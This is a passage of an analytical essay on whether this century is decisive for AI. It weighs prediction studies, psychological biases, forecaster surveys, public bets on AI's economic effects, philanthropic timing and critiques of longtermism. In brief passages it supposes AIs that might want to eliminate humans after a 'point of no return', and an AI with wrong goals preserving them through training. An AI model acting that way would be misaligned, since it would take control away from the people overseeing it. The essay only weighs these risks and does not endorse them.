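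Even a complete list of claims would leave out half of what the table above requires. The false alarm rate is the proportion of ordinary times in which people think their time is decisive. Calculating it requires also counting the times when people didn't think so, which is difficult because there are no prophecies to record from those times.

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied an area with a nearly complete record, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Historians at the State Department later chose 1,723 of them, about one in 1,100, for the official history of US foreign policy. To measure how important each cable had seemed at the time, the researchers combined 22 pieces of information about it, such as its level of secrecy and whether the sender had marked it for senior officials.

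The senders' judgements had some value. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables dealt with the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution. When the researchers compared the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the scores separated the two groups well. They did much worse on the full collection, where the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. In the test with the realistic mix of cables, the scores identified 17 that historians would choose, along with 753 that they would not. A machine-learning model that also used the cables' text and was trained on earlier choices found 27, with 173 false alarms.

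About one in 45 of the cables picked out by the senders' scores was therefore historic, compared with one in 1,100 overall. That made the scores strong evidence by ordinary standards, since the cables they picked out were roughly 25 times more likely to be historic, but they were still wrong nearly every time because historic cables are so rare. MacAskill's argument has the same structure, though the comparison is loose. Diplomats mark a cable as urgent because someone needs to read it that day, not because they expect it to interest historians, and importance to foreign policy a few decades later is a much smaller matter than influence over the whole future.

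### Psychological evidence of self-importance

Psychologists have measured something close to the suspected bias, though mostly in how people see their countries and themselves. For *We Made History* (2018), a team led by Franklin Zaromb asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. The national averages added up to 1,156%. Russian students claimed 61%, British students 55% and American students 30%, while Swiss students claimed the least, at 11% (Singal 2018, *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*).

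Even if those 35 countries had made all of history between them, the average answer should have been about 3%, but it was 33%. Nobody knows whether people overrate their own century as much as these students overrated their countries. If they do, dividing Karnofsky's estimate of a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century by the same factor would leave 1–3%, which is still a large probability for something so consequential.

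The study is a weak basis for any such correction. The students in each country came from a single university, and pride in one's country explained only about 4% of the differences between answers. *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, a blog post, objects that the question was vague, that the students could not answer "don't know", and that people are bad at thinking in percentages. Nobody asked the students about other countries, so a high answer may reflect bad arithmetic rather than narcissism. A student who gave Britain 55% might also have given France 40% and China 60%.

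A later experiment found that people exaggerate the contributions of even fictitious territories if they know more about those than the others. According to The Psychologist, this suggests that nationalism cannot be the only cause, and that people can reduce the error by thinking about the other regions one by one. Someone who thinks their own time is decisive could do the same with periods of history. Comparing this century with "the rest of history" makes it easy to forget the invention of writing, the rise of the world religions and the development of the atomic bomb, among other things. The future is harder to break down because nobody knows what it will contain.

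In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a French television programme. In the largest study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality test. Some then filled it in again as they would have done ten years earlier, and others as they expected to do ten years later. The researchers compared the change people predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered, for example comparing 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group reported.

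Quoidbach and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 2,717 people about their values and 7,130 about their tastes and friendships. In a small experiment with 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years before. The researchers concluded that people treat the present as a "watershed moment" at which they have finally become who they will always be.

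Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the remembered changes could have been wrong, and that someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction may sensibly predict no change. The researchers had anticipated parts of both objections. People are unlikely to misremember who their best friend was, and a separate group who simply rated how much they would "change as a person" showed the same pattern.

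Later work followed the same people over time. In a long-running American survey, 2,390 people predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in ten years, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their satisfaction changed by an average of 0.97 points, up or down, while they had predicted an average change of 0.82. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, took a similar gap as support for the illusion. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Both descriptions are correct, and together they suggest that people underestimate change slightly on average, although most individuals do not. Some of the gap may also be noise, since people's answers vary from one survey to the next even if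 their lives do not.

The evidence on personality is stronger. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. But records of 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as life satisfaction, health or income, and often more.

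None of these studies shows that people exaggerate the importance of their generation. The end-of-history illusion might even count against sceptics, because people who underestimate change would be slow to see a revolution coming. It is more of a problem for believers in lock-in, who expect a period of enormous change followed by permanence. If people routinely think they have finished changing, they may also be too quick to imagine a civilisation whose values have finished changing. The researchers did not test this analogy between a person and a civilisation, though Jarrett asked in 2013 whether the bias extended to human culture in general.

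Two other studies deal more directly with generations. In an experiment described in The New Republic, the psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen asked 200 American adults to imagine an infant and guess when the most important public event of that person's lifetime would happen. About 80% chose an age between 11 and 30. People seem to expect such events to come in youth, which would lead each generation to look for its own in different decades. In UC Santa Barbara's *Kids These Days*, the psychologist John Protzko describes adults who believed that today's children read less for pleasure. They thought only the present generation was deficient, rather than seeing a steady decline from one generation to the next. Telling some adults that they were poorly read changed both their opinion of children and their memories of the past. That is direct evidence that people can mistake a change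 in themselves for a break in history, although the mistake concerned other people's faults and not their own importance.

### Status, money and company interest

DeBoer makes the most personal version of the charge of bias. He suggests that writers who expect AI to transform everything have a deep need to believe they live in important times, because they think they are important or want to be. He also says there is a market for this belief, citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who in his view has made a successful career of telling readers that enormous changes are imminent, in terms too vague to disprove.

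Institutions can have similar incentives. When Karnofsky relied on Open Philanthropy's reports about economic growth, past AI forecasts and the chance of human-level AI, he disclosed that he was its co-chief executive. His position does not make the reports wrong. But an organisation that pays for research into whether its own priorities are sensible is not an outside check on them, and researchers whose salaries depend on AI being dangerous have an incentive to keep concluding that it is dangerous.

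The sums in the AI industry are far larger. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) reports that people in Silicon Valley expect an extraordinary take-off within a couple of years. He warns that if they are wrong, US financial markets could crash, because investors have bet heavily on a few technology companies. An executive who needs those investors would say AI is important whether or not it was. Suppose the chance of hearing this is 95% if AI will be decisive and 90% if it will not. The Bayes factor is then 1.06, so the statement is practically worthless as evidence.

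Warnings are harder to explain by greed. Garton Ash notes that more than a thousand insiders at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have signed an open letter calling for a deliberate slowdown. An employee who wants to slow down the work that pays them gives better evidence of what they believe than an executive who is raising money. Still, the evidence is imperfect, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a slowdown that bound every company could protect the leaders from competitors. Signing may also bring status among colleagues who already agree. Even a sincere warning can be wrong, since Miller appears to have been sincere when he made his failed prediction.

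Sceptics have motives too. An investor who dislikes regulation would rather hear that AI is an ordinary product, and an expert whose skills AI might replace has a reason to doubt that it will. One of deBoer's readers wondered whether deBoer was projecting his own urge to believe that the present is an ordinary period of history. If each side can explain the other's beliefs by motive, those explanations do little to settle who is right.

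### What believers can say in reply

Believers can point out that people also mistake decisive times for ordinary ones. Psychologists who study disasters use the term "normalcy bias" for the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, even when a fire alarm is ringing or a river is rising. The fishiness argument therefore also applies to the belief that one's time is ordinary. If 70% of people living at a decisive time would think it ordinary, as would 90% of those living at an ordinary time, then that belief would have a Bayes factor of only about 1.3 in favour of an ordinary time.

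Because of normalcy bias, sceptics cannot treat their own disbelief as a neutral starting point, though the bias doesn't show that the present is decisive. There is also no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, since someone may underestimate how much AI will change the world and still overestimate their own part in it.

A second reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Franck and his colleagues had spent years on the bomb and had every reason to think their work mattered more than anyone else's. But they were right that other countries could build one, and anyone who knew the physics could have checked. Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had named among the offenders, answered the suggestion about motives mainly with calculations in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. Bias is a good reason to discount someone's word, but a much weaker reason to discount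 a calculation that others can repeat. The later steps of the case about AI, however, rest more on judgement than on anything like physics.

Some believers also say they resisted the conclusion at first. Karnofsky writes that his own first reaction to forecasts of transformative AI this century was that "it's really out-there and wild." He hesitated most over an argument close to MacAskill's, that few centuries can be the most important. If this is accurate, he took the main objection seriously before rejecting it, and did not simply adopt a flattering idea as soon as he met it.

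But stories of reluctant conversion are common among people who turn out to be wrong. Miller rejected the Bible's authority as a young man. After he returned to Christianity, he studied the Bible for two years before he arrived at his date, then waited more than a decade to preach about it in public. Careful study can correct a mistake only if the method can reveal it. People who considered the argument about AI and remained unconvinced also have less reason to write about it, so readers mostly hear from converts.

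Karnofsky accepts that many people throughout history have claimed enormous stakes for their causes and that most must have been wrong. He says the key question is whether his claim has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it, and that anyone who has read this far into his series is well placed to judge. Such readers do know the arguments better than most people, but they are also the ones who found the early instalments convincing enough to continue.

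The economist Philip Trammell has described how this can mislead a whole community. If an argument has ten steps, and each one persuades 90% of the people who reach it, only 35% will accept the conclusion. But whichever step a sceptic rejects, 90% of the people who considered it accepted it. Believers will therefore find that each objection looks weak to nearly everyone who knows the reply, even though most people who started the argument rejected one of its steps. A fairer test would be to pay people with no interest in the subject to study the whole argument, then count how many it convinced.

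## Forecasts, surveys and wagers

Superforecasters are fairly close to disinterested on the subject of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 paper on the panel's design, defines them as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. Those contests were mostly about geopolitics, so superforecasters did not earn the title through their views on AI, and a decisive decade would not raise their standing. If they expected little from AI while people in the field expected a great deal, the charge of bias against the field would look much stronger.

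### What forecasters without a stake expect

The two groups expect almost the same thing. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel's organisers asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the average probabilities for the top three levels, and the first row of the table shows the remaining probability.

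| Importance of AI by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of the decade (like credit cards) or less | 30% | 34.5% |
| Technology of the century (like electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium (like agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch (like the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

Both groups therefore see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture within fourteen years. Superforecasters had been more sceptical. Among the 264 respondents who also answered in summer 2025, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The superforecasters, the less committed group, moved further. New evidence explains this more easily than flattery does, although they read the same news as everyone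 else and may have followed the crowd.

The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

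The wording leaves room for error. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance, which is a harder standard. The question is also about what other panellists will agree on, which is easy to confuse with what will happen. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" has not given rapid progress a one-in-four chance. Readers found this kind of error in the institute's account of an earlier question, and the institute revised both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

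Superforecasters' track records also come mostly from questions that resolve soon, so they are weak evidence of skill at predicting 2047. On one short-term question about AI, the panel was probably too cautious. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. When the survey opened, the highest figure for any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

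Economists tend to expect less dramatic change. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects. The typical forecast was only slightly faster growth. This is consistent with AI being a technology of the century, since electricity spread through the American economy without moving growth far from its usual rate.

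### Inside the industry and outside it

The gap is wider between people who build AI and the general public. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared the company's own staff with US adults, both polled in August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

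Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed about the next few years, for several possible reasons. The staff see new models before anyone else does. They also chose to work at an AI company, gain if it succeeds, and may have been more likely to answer if they were enthusiastic. The percentages don't show how much each of these contributes. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a result of that importance makes the staff's answer look better than the public's.

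The question was about one ability, and a Nobel-level discovery need not decide anything permanently. The public's lower figure also doesn't mean that most people expect AI to be trivial. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of experts. Only 23% of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 73% of experts. So many people who expect AI to change a great deal also expect to lose from it, and the belief doesn't flatter them.

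### Forecasting from the length of a search

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to keep enthusiasm out of his forecast. He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. His report on "semi-informative priors" is the source of the 20% chance of AGI by 2100 that Karnofsky used to answer the charge of improbability.

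The simplest version treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let *f* be the probability someone would have given to success in the first year, before anyone had tried. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule sets *f* at one half, which is too high because nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year. Davidson preferred about one in 300, with a range from one in 100 to one in 1,000. He based this partly on how often ambitious research fields reach their goals and how long mathematicians take to prove notable conjectures. After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the formula gives these results.

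| Chance given to the first year | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 7% |

Counting each year as one trial leaves out the growth of the field. If researchers put as much effort into the 16 years after 2020 as into the previous 64, those 16 years should count as 64 trials. With *f* at one in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from 4% to 15%. Davidson made versions of the model that measured effort by researchers' time and by computing power. His overall estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

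These numbers were a useful reply to anyone who thought only enthusiasts could take the possibility of AGI this century seriously. They are no longer a sensible forecast, because the method deliberately ignores how well AI works. By 2026, the simple version included six more years without AGI, so its estimated chance of AGI by 2036 had fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI had gone from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures in that time.

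Forecasters now mostly start from measured performance. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, originally used METR's measurements to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. The group defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports better modelling, more evidence and slightly earlier dates.

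Such forecasts change with new evidence, but they also swing back and forth. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work on the project, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). A decision that makes sense only if AGI arrives in one particular year is therefore a poor one. People who forecast AI for a living also have a greater stake in AI being important than superforecasters do, so the panel remains a useful check on them.

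### DeBoer's offer

Unlike survey respondents, people who bet can lose money by exaggerating. In 2024, deBoer argued that people should presume their own time is ordinary. In February 2026, he offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes the challenge, in which deBoer said that the economy would stay basically "normal". He chose economic statistics because he thought terms like "AGI" and "the Singularity" let people change the criteria later.

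DeBoer would win his proposed bet only if 17 conditions all held on 14 February 2029. The play-money prediction market Manifold lists them in full on its page *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*

| Measure | Range in which deBoer could still win |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower |
| US output after inflation, compared with February 2026 | Between 30% lower and 35% higher |
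| Growth in output per hour | No more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 share index, compared with February 2026 | Between 60% lower and 225% higher |
| Employment in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers | Down by no more than 45% |
| Jobs in any single official occupational category | Down by less than 50% |
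| Share of income going to the top 1% | Below 35% |

DeBoer could win his bet on a normal economy even if the economy changed enormously within these limits. Output per hour could grow by 6% a year for three years, about three times the usual growth rate of American income per person. At the same time, two-fifths of the country's programmers, accountants and lawyers could lose their jobs, and unemployment could reach 17%, higher than during the pandemic.

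DeBoer could also lose even if AI had changed little. A pandemic or a war might push unemployment past 18%, and a commenter who appears to be deBoer wrote, under a post by the economist Arnold Kling, that it was hard to find thresholds that only AI would break. If "occupational category" covers narrow jobs, a collapse in work for translators would be enough for him to lose. Kling warned about this wording in *AI and the Economy* and gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. But he did not share deBoer's scepticism, because he expected many or all of the thresholds to be broken within six to eight years.

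Traders on Manifold gave deBoer almost the same chance, 61%, in late February. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* had a separate market for each condition, and the one about occupational categories stood at 71%. A commenter there put the individual conditions at 87–92%. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, all 17 would hold only 17% of the time, so traders must have expected several to fail together if any did. Even some people who back deBoer expect rapid AI progress. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a forum user agreed with every condition except the one about occupations, but predicted that AI would beat benchmarks faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

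Alexander did not accept. He proposed a ten-year bet instead, and the two had not agreed on terms by 18 February, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer. DeBoer saw the longer bet as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. That would be a fair complaint against someone who expected half of all jobs to disappear within a couple of years.

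DeBoer's bet is less fair to Alexander, judging by the forecasts he published in June, because he could lose it even if nearly all of them are right. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance by 2034. He then gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of such work within three years after that. If those two chances are independent, the probability that AI reaches that level by 2027 and does half of such work within three years is about 6%, and much of the effect would come after deBoer's deadline. In the scenario Alexander thinks most likely, half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s.

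### Longer bets on growth

The economist Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky made a bet over a longer period, which Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet in every earlier twenty-year period.

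Fourfold growth over twenty years requires an average of 7.2% a year, but the explosion could come late. If the world economy grew by 3% a year until 2040 and by 30% a year after that, Karnofsky would win by the end of 2044. He breaks even at a one-in-six chance of winning, so he can take the bet without thinking he is likely to win. The terms cover a collapse from any cause, including one unrelated to AI. Caplan is also the judge, and he has promised to count strange production that official statistics miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

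MacAskill, who in 2020 thought the idea of a hinge of history "fishy", has now made a bet of this kind too, on the side of rapid change. In August 2026 he and two others staked $60,000, including $10,000 of his own, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Growth of 15% a year would be about seven times America's usual rate. The bet is attractive to MacAskill's side if the chance of winning is above 20%.

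Bets like these probably understate believers' confidence. A prize of $40,000 is worth less in a world that has suddenly become much richer, and nothing if nobody survives to collect it. Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, but after explosive growth, much of that work might come too late. A public bet also brings attention, however, which can make it worth taking at poor odds. The 20% is therefore only a rough guide to what anyone involved believes.

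### What nobody has bet on

These surveys and bets are about when AI will reach some level of ability and how it will affect the economy, whereas the disputed claim is about influence over the very long-run future. AI could transform the economy without giving anyone that influence, just as electricity changed almost everyone's work and home without permanently fixing anyone's values. People could also have that influence while the economy looked normal. In 1945, nobody could have learned from American output or employment figures that a weapon able to threaten civilisation had arrived.

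The panel's 80% chance of AGI this century therefore supports only the first of Karnofsky's three steps. If AGI of that kind counts as transformative and the other two steps have a 50% chance each, the probability of a decisive century is 20%. If they have a 5% chance each, it is 0.2%. Superforecasters who rank AI with agriculture have not said that anyone can steer it, and the first farmers did not control the effects of farming.

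Dates matter to someone deciding whether to act now or leave resources to better-informed successors. In MacAskill's example, waiting is a mistake if there is more than a 25% chance that the opportunity disappears first. If AGI would end the opportunity, the panel's figures imply a 20% chance of that by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so waiting until 2039 would be reasonable but waiting until 2050 would not. If the resources double in the meantime, the threshold rises to 62.5%, and even waiting until 2065 would be just about defensible.

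Alexander is unusual in giving numbers for lasting influence itself. He defines a "point of no return" after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate people and, if they do not, a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential. He also thinks that a really good alignment team with plenty of time and computing power would lower the chance of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one. This is very close to the disputed claim, because it is an estimate of how much depends on what a few people do. But he admits that he does not understand the alignment techniques well enough to see all their flaws, and nobody will be able to observe both outcomes to check the difference.

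Smaller events could still provide evidence, such as a speedup in AI research as AI takes over more of it, especially if computing power grows slowly. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how far progress would accelerate and how society would change, given various hypothetical developments. If leading companies automated most of their research and the pace hardly changed, a sudden grab for power would look less likely. It would look more likely if the pace rose and the leader pulled steadily further ahead of its rivals.

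Other events bear more directly on whether a choice could last. Forecasters could ask when a government will first let AI run a police or military force without officers who can refuse an order, and whether a later government will manage to reverse that decision. They could also ask when researchers will be able to give a model a chosen set of goals and show that those goals survive further training and attempts to remove them. Lock-in would be more feasible if researchers could do this, whoever chose the goals. If they repeatedly failed, it would be harder for anyone to preserve their own values on purpose, though an AI with the wrong goals might still preserve its own.

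Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause in AI development if the United States approached China now, and about a 40% chance that the two countries will agree on one before the point of no return. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. An agreement that both sides could verify would show that people in the 2020s or 2030s had real influence over AI, but would leave many of the most important decisions to the next generation.

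## Decision and ethical arguments: what the belief permits

Anyone with money to give can also leave decisions to the next generation. In 2020 MacAskill generally recommended this to people who want to help the distant future, because he expected their successors to be better informed. Whether this is good advice depends partly on how likely those successors are to still have a choice.

### Giving now or later

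In MacAskill's example, a fund with a 5% annual return grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return were one percentage point higher than economic growth, the fund would also become about seven times as large relative to the world economy. Waiting 200 years to spend it seems to lose very little, since that is only one five-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years.

Trammell's model of philanthropy, which MacAskill uses, also allows for opportunities that improve, get worse or disappear. For a small gift, a simplified version of the comparison is

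value of waiting a year, relative to giving now = (1 + *r*) × (1 + *g*) × (1 − *δ*)

Here *r* is the return on the investment, *g* is the change in how much good each pound can do, and *δ* is the chance that extinction or lock-in removes the opportunity during the year. Waiting is better if the result is above 1. With a 5% return and *g* at zero, waiting is better if *δ* is below about 4.8%.

If a donor waits 200 years to give, Ord's one-in-six risk per century reduces the expected gain only from 17,000-fold to 12,000-fold. A 2% chance each year of losing the opportunity would reduce it to about 300-fold. At 5% a year, the donor could expect to do only 0.6 times as much good as by giving immediately.

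The expert panel's forecasts imply roughly a 2% chance of AGI each year. If AGI would end every opportunity to influence the future, a donor who waited until 2050 would have 3.2 times as much money and a 60% chance of being able to use it, so waiting would do 1.9 times as much good in expectation as giving now. People who think AI makes giving urgent therefore need to show that a given sum does more good now than it would later, as well as that waiting risks being too late.

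Diminishing returns are one reason for donors not to leave all their spending until 2050. If the good they do rises only with the square root of their total spending, waiting until then does just 1.08 times as much good as spending now, and the best plan is to spend some money at each date. Some work also takes years, however much donors spend. Donors in 2050 could not immediately give a new researcher ten years of experience or find out how a law would work in practice.

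MacAskill shows how to compare a known opportunity with an uncertain later one. Suppose a donor's best use of some money today is worth 1, and a successor has an even chance of finding a use worth 2 or one worth 0.5. The successor's expected result is 1.25, so the donor should wait. If the chance of finding the better use is only 10%, the expected result falls to 0.65 and the donor should spend now. Someone who expects AI to remove most of the good options is closer to the second case.

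Real funds also tend to grow more slowly than these calculations assume. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left Boston about $4,400 to lend out at interest for 200 years, and told the city to spend part of it after the first century. By 1990 the fund held nearly $5 million, roughly a thousand times the original sum before adjusting for inflation, even though Boston had followed his instructions fairly closely.

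Donors can probably pass money on for only the next thousand years or so, but MacAskill adds in a footnote that even a very low chance of passing it on for longer could be worth a lot, because the fund might by then own a significant fraction of the world's wealth. If its returns beat economic growth by one percentage point a year, a fund that began at one-millionth the size of the world economy would reach about 2% of it after a thousand years. That would give people who had been dead for centuries great power over the living, so waiting can be as presumptuous as acting, and governments would have good reason to tax or break up the fund long before then.

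### Tiny probabilities of vast value

The 300-fold gain from waiting 200 years, with a 2% risk each year, is an average. The gift would have about a 98% chance of doing no good at all and about a 2% chance of a 17,000-fold gain. Many people would dislike that gamble, and some arguments about existential risk depend on far smaller chances.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, collects several longtermist arguments in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021). In one, Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ conscious beings will eventually exist, and concludes that lowering existential risk by only a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion people. Multiplying those figures actually gives a result a trillion times larger. If an error that large doesn't change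 the conclusion, better evidence about the future probably won't either.

In another example, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk by this amount. By their own reckoning, they would have no reason to prefer either button. In expectation, the second button saves only about 80 of the eight billion people now alive, so nearly all its value comes from people who may never exist.

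Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any certain benefit. One remedy is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but this fails when many people act together. Suppose 100,000 people each lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Each could dismiss their effect as negligible, yet together they lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. MacAskill says nobody has a good theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits, and he counts this among the questions that future generations may answer better.

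Believers in AI risk can fairly reply that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is not tiny, but the effect of any one project may be tiny, and it may be unclear whether the project helps or harms. Nobody could measure the difference between a grant that lowers the risk by one in 100 million and one that raises it by the same amount, for instance by attracting talented people who later make AI more powerful. When the stakes are vast, a donor who misjudges the direction of such a small effect could choose the worst use of money while believing it to be the best.

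Arguing from the danger to people alive today is safer. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 Americans in expectation, worth at least $3.4 trillion by that standard. A government could therefore justify spending heavily on AI safety without caring about foreigners or anyone unborn, provided it had good evidence that the spending would work. It would not need to think this century uniquely important, as Roussos and colleagues also concluded in their survey. But the same reasoning would never favour saving 80 living people over a million.

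How confident someone should be before acting also depends on who would be harmed if they are wrong. Someone who spends their own savings on AI safety mostly risks wasting them. Someone who builds a dangerous machine, or uses force to stop others from building it, imposes the risk on people who may have weighed the evidence differently. A 10% probability that AI will determine the future could be enough to justify spending the savings, but not building the machine or using force.

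### What the critics fear

Crary argues that longtermism weakens this distinction. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she says the danger comes from combining two claims: that humanity is at a uniquely important time, and that every additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Together they make even a slight improvement in the odds of survival seem valuable enough to justify "almost any means, however seemingly callous or appalling". She acknowledges that some longtermists actively oppose extreme measures, but thinks their theory has too few safeguards against them.

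She also objects to the power of longtermist donors. Wealthy foundations can decide what counts as doing good and answer to almost nobody, and their tax exemptions reduce the money that voters control. Longtermism encourages donors to see themselves as "world saviours" instead of asking whether the system that made them rich is unjust. One of the movement's biggest funders, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023. Crary regards suspicions of fraud as secondary, because she would object to this influence even if every donor obeyed the law.

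Her objection to unaccountable money is strong, but it applies equally to a foundation that fights malaria. It supports more democratic control of foundations and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Her complaint about priorities is more specific to longtermism. Ord and MacAskill treat climate change as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to end humanity. Yet climate change is already killing people and displacing others, many of them from groups that have long suffered injustice.

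Torres worries that people who believe everything is at stake may use "extraordinary means" to stop anyone who stands in their way. As evidence of intolerance, Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a short critique. If true, this is a bad sign in a movement that needs critics to find its mistakes, though it is far less serious than violence.

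Some of Torres's quotations in Current Affairs make longtermists sound more ruthless than they are. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but leaves out his opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres also quotes his description of the collapse of civilisation as "a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. A philosopher can work out what a moral theory implies without recommending that anyone act on it alone.

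Still, people can use a theory to do harm that its inventors never imagined. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, makes this point in a column reprinted by Common Dreams (2021). Marx did not foresee a regime terrorising people in his name, yet Lenin and Stalin used his vision of communism to justify their crimes. Singer does not suggest that today's longtermists would tolerate atrocities. He advises them to choose ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now and in the near future.

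That is a useful test. Early detection of new diseases and better protection against the theft of AI models would be worth having even in an unimportant century, whereas constant surveillance of everyone would be hard to defend. But Singer also says, without offering evidence, that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the distant future as almost anything else. If AI is the greatest danger, work on AI is more likely to improve it. Crary rejects Singer's advice for a different reason, arguing that effective altruism would still overlook the unjust institutions that cause much of the suffering.

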